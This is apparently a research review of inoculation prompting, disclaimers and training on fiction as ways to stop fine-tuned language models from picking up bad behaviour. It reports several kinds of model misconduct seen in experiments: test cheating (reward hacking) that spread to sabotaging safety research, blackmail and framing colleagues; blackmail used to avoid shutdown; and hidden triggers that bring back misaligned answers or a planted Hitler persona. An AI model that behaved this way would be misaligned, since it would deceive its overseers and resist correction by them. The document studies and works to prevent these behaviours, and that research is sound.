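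Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the underlying experiments, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, such requests reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. By comparison, later safety training on ordinary chats removed the misalignment in chats, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

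Anthropic has since adopted the method. According to company reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic used it in some high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

The label doesn't stop a model from cheating during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on almost every training task when an added instruction pointed toward a loophole, but almost never after it was removed. A model that cheats this often may get little practice at solving the tasks honestly.

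Independent replications have had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass them. Models that learned to cheat became more likely to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable for these problems, a technique called inoculation, models still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had not learned to cheat. Another group, whose tests Jose and Stastny borrowed, had found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

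Jose and Stastny then asked whether a model could learn the excuse beforehand, so that nobody would need to add it to each task. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as useful because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favorably of cheating, defended that view when challenged, and rated its own cheating more highly.

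But when the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Even before it learned to cheat, it had behaved somewhat worse on one test. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. In a separate test, similar documents did create a new link between cheating and particular ethical views. A general belief that a behavior is acceptable may therefore have little of the effect of requesting that behavior in each training example.

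### How the behavior comes back

When a prompt says the insecure code is for a class, it gives the model a reason for the code, but the same text also appears before every bad answer. The model may therefore learn to behave badly after similar text. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data or its label.

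Dubiński and colleagues trained new models on Betley's educational set and repeated the standard questions. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the rate was much higher for some questions. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case, so the classroom setting did not produce them by itself. GPT-4o models trained on the educational set hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. Dubiński and colleagues don't explain why the two models differ.

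The misbehavior was also broader than the training examples. These models were fine-tuned only on insecure code requested for a good reason, but one of them answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. The stated purpose had kept the models from misbehaving in ordinary conversations, but what they had learned was still harmful.

Conditional misalignment can arise without any label. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions, but when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary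 conversation, but 25% of the time when asked to format its answer like code. A model seems able to condition its misbehavior on almost any feature that separates the bad examples from the good ones, and a purpose label is a very consistent one.

Inoculation prompts left similar triggers. After GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code under an instruction to be malicious, some harmless instructions about honesty or plain speaking also brought out misaligned answers. Those harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

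The clearest example used a planted persona. The training data mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions in a distinctive format, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Models trained on this data alone gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for theirs in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an inoculation, an added instruction about playing an unexpected character. Four never claimed to be Hitler, three did so in at most 1% of answers, and the inoculation failed in one.

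When the researchers restored the instruction, the other nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Other instructions about role-play could have the same effect, including instructions not to take on unexpected characters. The results varied greatly between training runs. The same harmless instruction might have no effect on one model and trigger the persona 90% of the time in another. The effect on general misalignment was smaller. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models that had no inoculation.

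A more specific instruction made the trigger narrower. When the instruction asked for answers that a famous person of the twentieth century might give, none of the trained models claimed to be Hitler without it, and only very similar instructions brought the persona back. That is encouraging, but developers would have to know a lot about what was hidden in their data to write such an instruction.

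Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the model's internal activity just before it answered. Prompts that put the model in a state similar to its state during training were more likely to bring the behavior back, and this similarity predicted the outcome better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation in one family of models and covers only two behaviors, but it may help developers search for triggers they wouldn't otherwise think of.

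The weakness also appears at a stage of training before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special marker to label unsafe material at that stage, much as source tags label web pages in pretraining. The resulting model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to as much as 0.51 when a prompt contained a related cue.

### Training on the model's own answers

Despite these failures, inoculation seemed to work very well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, possibly because a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own answers. If the label already leads it to give those answers, it should have little left to learn.

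Dubiński and colleagues tested this with obviously false answers to trivia questions. They instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully, then trained it on its own answers. So that it had something to learn, they kept only answers with no words beginning with "a". They trained another copy on Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions. In a related experiment, they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's answers, with and without the reasoning Qwen wrote before answering. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the researchers restored the training instruction.

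| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the effect and removed the misalignment that had appeared under similar or opposite instructions. But the same approach did not substantially help Qwen3-32B, so developers can't rely on it.

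Reasoning may help because it repeats the purpose in each example. When the model notes that the user wants a wrong answer, that note acts as a label and fits the answer better than a fixed instruction would. But much of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the reasoning, so part of the improvement must have another cause.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest two more reasons for Anthropic's better results. Cheating on a test may be less closely tied to malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona, which would make the connection easier to break. Anthropic also evaluated its models without the training instruction, so its tests could have missed misalignment that depended on it. In one variant, MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished attempts at tasks, added a label that allowed cheating, and trained a model to reproduce them. This did not prevent misalignment, which is further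 evidence that how the model came to produce the behavior matters.

### A mismatch between training and use

Some of the benefit of inoculation may have nothing to do with stating a purpose. Suppose every training example begins with the same fact about snow leopards, followed by a response in capitals. A model might learn to write in capitals only when the fact is present. A researcher who tested it without the fact would wrongly conclude that including the fact in training had kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

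Africa and Holmes cite earlier work that attributes part of the effect of inoculation to this cause. It can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed but irrelevant sentence did little to prevent emergent misalignment in Tan and colleagues' placebo tests. But Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions still had some effect, though a smaller one. An experiment that compares a label with no label will therefore tend to overstate how much the label's meaning contributes. Comparing the label with an irrelevant sentence of similar length and style gives a better estimate.

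Another sign of a mismatch is that good habits weaken along with bad ones. A model that has seen useful behavior only after the label may not produce it without the label. This may be why GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less thoroughly when Tan and colleagues inoculated it against Spanish, although this did not happen in a smaller model.

### Labelling some examples and not others

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one label for every example leaves it unclear when the model should show each habit. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French, but nearly all the French examples are in capitals. If every example carries an instruction to use capitals, nothing in the data shows that the model should write French without that instruction, or that it should avoid capitals when given other instructions.

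Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, labels only the examples that contain the bad habit or might contain it. The few examples that are clearly clean get a variety of ordinary prompts instead. In the French case, the clean examples are in French without the capitals, and their prompts come in four kinds:

- a neutral request to be a supportive assistant
- an unrelated statement, such as a fact about snow leopards
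- an instruction with the opposite meaning, such as to use only lowercase letters
- an explicit instruction to reject the request for capitals

Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction against the behavior could trigger it, and the prompts with opposite meanings address this problem. The researchers also repeat the clean examples, which made up only 5% of the data in their main tests but 25% of training after repetition.

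The researchers tested six combinations of a good habit and a bad one, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The bad habits included flattery, poetic prose, and dangerous medical advice. Compared with labelling every example, labelling only the suspect ones reduced the bad habit under unrelated prompts in all six cases and, on average, preserved more of the good habit. It also lowered the rate of emergent misalignment in the three cases that involved harmful advice.

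Repetition alone does not explain these gains. Repeating the clean examples just as often but keeping the label on all of them improved the results less. Varied prompts for the clean examples also worked better on average than one neutral prompt, which fits the idea that a model needs examples of where the bad behavior doesn't belong.

In real data, somebody has to decide which examples are clean, and they can make two kinds of mistake. In experiments, giving ordinary prompts without the label to examples that contained the bad habit let it spread to ordinary use, whereas putting the label on clean examples did little harm. The practical rule is therefore to label every doubtful example. Tagging jokes on a news site is different, because tagging serious pages by mistake makes the tag mean very little. Labelling clean examples in fine-tuning data also weakens the label's meaning, but that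 can be useful. Replacing half of the labelled bad answers with clean ones roughly halved how often the label brought out the bad habit.

Typing the label can still produce the bad behavior. Africa and Holmes applied the stratified method to three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. When they typed the English label back in, 12% to 32% of the answers were misaligned in the cases they could assess, so they replaced the label with a new token that no user can type. They taught the model what the token meant using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behavior. They then used the token as the label during fine-tuning and deleted it before anyone used the model.

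In the same tests, typing the English label now led to misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. For a model trained on dangerous sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. But the bad behavior remained. An automated search with access to the models' internal weights found strings of text that brought back much of it in one model and some of it in another.

The hidden label also failed for some behaviors. In a harassment test that asked for abusive replies, one model scored 25 out of 100 for abuse when trained with the English label and 50 when trained with the hidden label. The hidden label did no better at preventing a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics. Africa and Holmes also found that one of the three models lost part of the good habit they wanted to keep. Models trained on the same examples with an English label did not, so the loss came from the new token.

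## Text labelled as fiction, false or forbidden

An instruction placed before a bad answer can keep a model from learning to give such answers, at least in ordinary use. Most experiments have found, however, that a warning around a false document has very little effect.

In 2026, Harry Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 10,000 artificial documents about an invented event, the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the Paris Olympics. The documents treated the victory as real and included Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Strongly worded notices before and after each document said that none of it had happened. After training, the models still answered questions as if the story were true.

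In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-8B. After training on documents with notices marking them as fiction, the model identified their claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, compared with an average of 15% after training on the same documents without notices. The notices therefore gave no visible benefit. However, models readily follow such a notice when they read the document in a prompt.

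Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also trained a model on examples of misbehavior labelled as forbidden. The model adopted the misbehavior at nearly the same rate as one trained on the examples without the label.

In an earlier study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that whether a warning label weakens a model's belief in a claim depends partly on how plausible the claim is. They began each document with a sentence saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. The sentence weakened belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference to belief in plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. A longer notice that identified the false parts did not help with plausible claims either. When asked, the models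 easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy. They may not use this ability during training, or they may recognize the falsehood and absorb the claim anyway.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that kept the model from believing false facts. They rewrote the material as chats, each beginning with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model did not believe the facts. Chats with notices of falsehood but no instruction to pretend helped only with absurd claims. Putting an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents helped more than a notice did, but didn't fully prevent belief. The instruction and the chat format therefore both seem to matter.

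### Editing the learning signal

Penman's remedy is to leave the text unmarked and change what the model learns from it. In fine-tuning, each document produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the model's parameters to make that document more probable. Penman built a module called Goggles that edits the gradient before it takes effect. The original model stays fixed, and all the learning happens in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. For each token, the module receives:

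- the internal activity entering the adapter
- the gradient arriving at the adapter's output
- the adapter's current output, which reflects what it has already learned

The module uses these to compute a correction and adds it to the gradient. After training, the module has no role and the adapter works like any other.

To train the module, Penman needed examples of how a model should answer if it had understood the label. These came from a teacher, the original model with a document in its prompt and a statement that the contents were fictional. The teacher answered questions as if from memory, mentioning that the subject was invented. A student then trained on the documents through the module, without seeing the statement. Penman adjusted the module to reduce this penalty:

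penalty = KL(student, teacher) on questions about the documents + λ × KL(student, original model) on unrelated questions

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Penman set λ to 1. The first term trains the module to convey the label, and the second keeps it from changing the rest of the model. The training data included about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects and four of Mayne's scenarios.

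Penman then froze the module and used it on new material. Two tests used thousands of documents each, about Sheeran and an imaginary dentist. The others used short texts about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the trained model treated the claims as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
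| Documents marked as fiction | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unmarked documents, with the module | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Unmarked documents plus the teacher's answers | 95% | 100% | – | – |

Penman reports an overall result of roughly 91% with the module. Scores on two general ability tests stayed about the same, and the module hardly affected the model's knowledge of real facts surrounding the invented ones.

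The last row shows a simpler method, distillation, in which the model learns from the documents while imitating the teacher's answers. It did at least as well as the module with the dentist and about as well with Sheeran, although an appendix gives its Sheeran score as 90% instead of 95%. But distillation needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman didn't try it on the 74 shorter cases because that would have required about a thousand more questions. The module took about 190 GPU-hours to train, after which it could handle new documents without any questions.

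A module can also convey where a document came from. Penman trained another module to treat documents as if Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had planted them to test whether models absorb false claims. Models trained through this module rejected the claims even more often. When they rejected claims about the dentist, they named Redwood as the source 79% of the time, but they never mentioned Redwood in answers to neutral questions.

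These results cover one model and one kind of adapter, and each new label or model needs its own module. The label also doesn't work if the later fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate than the module's training did. A developer still has to know which documents are fictional to be able to send them through the module. Penman hopes the method will let models train on examples of bad behavior without adopting that behavior, but tested the method only on factual claims.

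### Recognizing what someone wants and acting on it

Models also sometimes fail to act on what they have recognized in ordinary conversation. *They Infer What You Meant* studied people who share something they have made, some of whom want recognition and others criticism. Each pair of test messages had the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.", but one opened with the person expressing pride and the other with the person asking for blunt comments.

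Just before the model replied, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) was used to identify what the sender wanted. It was trained on seven phrasings of each wish and tested on an eighth. The probe was right every time in all six models, while a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When the sender only implied the wish, by saying the birdhouse was "a birthday present for my mom" or "going in my portfolio", the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the words-only classifier.

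When someone wanted recognition, three of the models held back unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Strengthening a related pattern in the weaker models' internal activity raised their rates to between 85% and 98%, which suggests that they had the information they needed but often failed to act on it.

Telling one of these models explicitly what the sender wanted worked nearly as well, raising its rate from 65% to 93%. But a vague reminder to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%, apparently because the model treated the reminder as encouragement to help. In two models, the internal adjustment also suppressed most of the criticism that other people had asked for.

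The evidence that models recognize a distinction is stronger than the evidence that they use it. In another test, the probe could distinguish people who wanted sympathy from people who wanted a solution 71% to 86% of the time, but strengthening the corresponding pattern affected replies no more than random changes did. All of these tests concern how models reply to a prompt, so they don't show that the same gap causes disclaimers to fail in training.

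### What kind of speaker would write this

Another account of how purpose affects learning focuses on the speaker a text implies. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ask how a model can tell truth from falsehood when its training text contains both and labels neither. They propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can learn these features as a "persona" and use them to predict what such a source would write about other subjects.

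One experiment used Alpaca, an early chat model, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe could predict better than chance, from the question alone, whether the model's answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning the model on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

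An experiment with invented arithmetic tested whether the training text has to contain such a group of speakers. Four speakers wrote equations using operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In the first dataset, two speakers were usually right about every operator and the other two were usually wrong. In the second, each speaker was right about different operators. Small models trained on the first dataset could use a speaker's reliability to predict how that speaker would use operators they hadn't seen the speaker use. When models were trained on the second dataset, which had no shared pattern of truthfulness, their predictions varied widely.

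This may explain the Sheeran result. The documents imitate news articles and forum threads, whose authors usually mean what they write, while the notices read as if someone else wrote them. A model that relies mainly on a document's style may learn from it as if the author were sincere. That is conjecture, since neither Joshi's experiments nor Penman's compare a sincere style with an obviously fictional one.

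Under Anthropic's persona selection model, which applies a similar idea to chatbots, training makes an assistant more like the sort of character who would give the replies it learns from. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret. If the developer trains it to lie that it doesn't know them, the theory predicts that it would become more willing to lie in general. Training it to answer that it can't share them would avoid this.

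The account similarly predicts that training an assistant to write a burglar's lines for a crime story, when a user asks for them, should produce a better storyteller, because a cooperative assistant would write them. If the same words appear as the assistant's own reply to an ordinary question, they suggest a criminal. A label should therefore work when it changes who seems to be speaking, or why. The success of the instruction to pretend fits this prediction, but the planted Hitler persona fits it only partly, because instructions about role-play kept it out of most ordinary conversations but later brought it back. Anthropic itself is unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the account explains.

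### Fiction written to teach

If models learn from fiction even when it is labelled as fiction, a developer can use stories to teach them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after finding that Claude models sometimes chose blackmail in test scenarios where it could save them from shutdown. They suspected that the models treated these scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. A related test supports this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

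The researchers therefore trained models on clearly fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories didn't target the test scenarios, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the characters' thoughts and reasons as well as their actions. Training on stories like these together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to a set of documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

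Including reasons also helped when the researchers trained on chats. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests lowered the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies brought it to about 1%. Training on advice to users facing their own dilemmas matched that improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and led to better behavior in a broader assessment.

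Many of the stories also showed healthy ways of thinking, such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would do.

It is also unclear how long such lessons last. In Kutasov's experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether similar documents still help after the kind of training that leading reasoning models receive. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the benefit appeared in tests similar to the documents but disappeared in more realistic tests or after training in reasoning.

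### Why a request works better than a disclaimer

The best-tested explanation is that a request makes the behavior easier to predict, which, as Tan and colleagues argue, leaves the model less to learn. A label that forbids the behavior should make it harder to predict and so leave the model more to learn. If the label lowers the probability of insecure code from 2% to 0.5%, for example, the training penalty, −log P, rises from 3.9 to 5.3.

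A notice that an article is false barely helps the model predict what the article will claim, because a false article could make countless different claims. If the notice raises the probability of the Sheeran claim from one in a million to one in 100,000, the penalty falls only from 13.8 to 11.5. On this account, most of the pressure to learn the claim remains.

Like the evidence from Wichers and colleagues, a test in *Anatomy of Post-Training* supports the claim about requests. Researchers planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data. Asking for the trait during training made the model show less of it later. Strengthening the trait directly in the model's internal activity also reduced it later, even though this gave the model no stated purpose.

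Kutasov and colleagues report the reverse effect with good behavior. Training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehavior more when an instruction to be ruthless came before the answers. The instruction made good answers less likely, so the model had more to learn from them.

Predictability does not fully explain why disclaimers fail. The longer notice that Slocum and colleagues used summarized the false claims, which should have made them easier to predict, yet the model's belief in the plausible ones hardly fell. Slocum and colleagues suggest that telling the model to pretend confines the learning to a part of the model used for role-play and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged, but they did not look inside the model to check. Penman suggests that a notice may have little influence because it is short compared with the document, but did not vary the notice's length. According to Penman,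 Mayne and colleagues found that a model can reach an unstable state in which it follows the notices, but further training moves it out of that state.

Models may also give too little weight to words such as "not". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes tests in which a special marker had accompanied unsafe material during training. A prompt that negated the instruction containing this marker often still brought out the bad behavior. The model seemed to respond more to the marker's presence than to the meaning of the sentence containing it.

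Models can learn to treat a label differently with enough training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed a short statement of a false fact in a tag before each training document about that fact, then tested the model with new false facts in the tag. The original model acted on a fact without mentioning the tag 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model's internal activity when it processed these facts, but they mostly disappeared after training.

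Sutradhar and Roger trained the model to believe whatever the tag contained. A developer could try the opposite, using thousands of varied examples to teach a model to change its later answers when a notice marks text as false. Penman's module already gets this kind of practice from its 4,000 subjects, but it learns to edit gradients and is never given a notice. Neither study tested whether a model could learn the same lesson from text alone.
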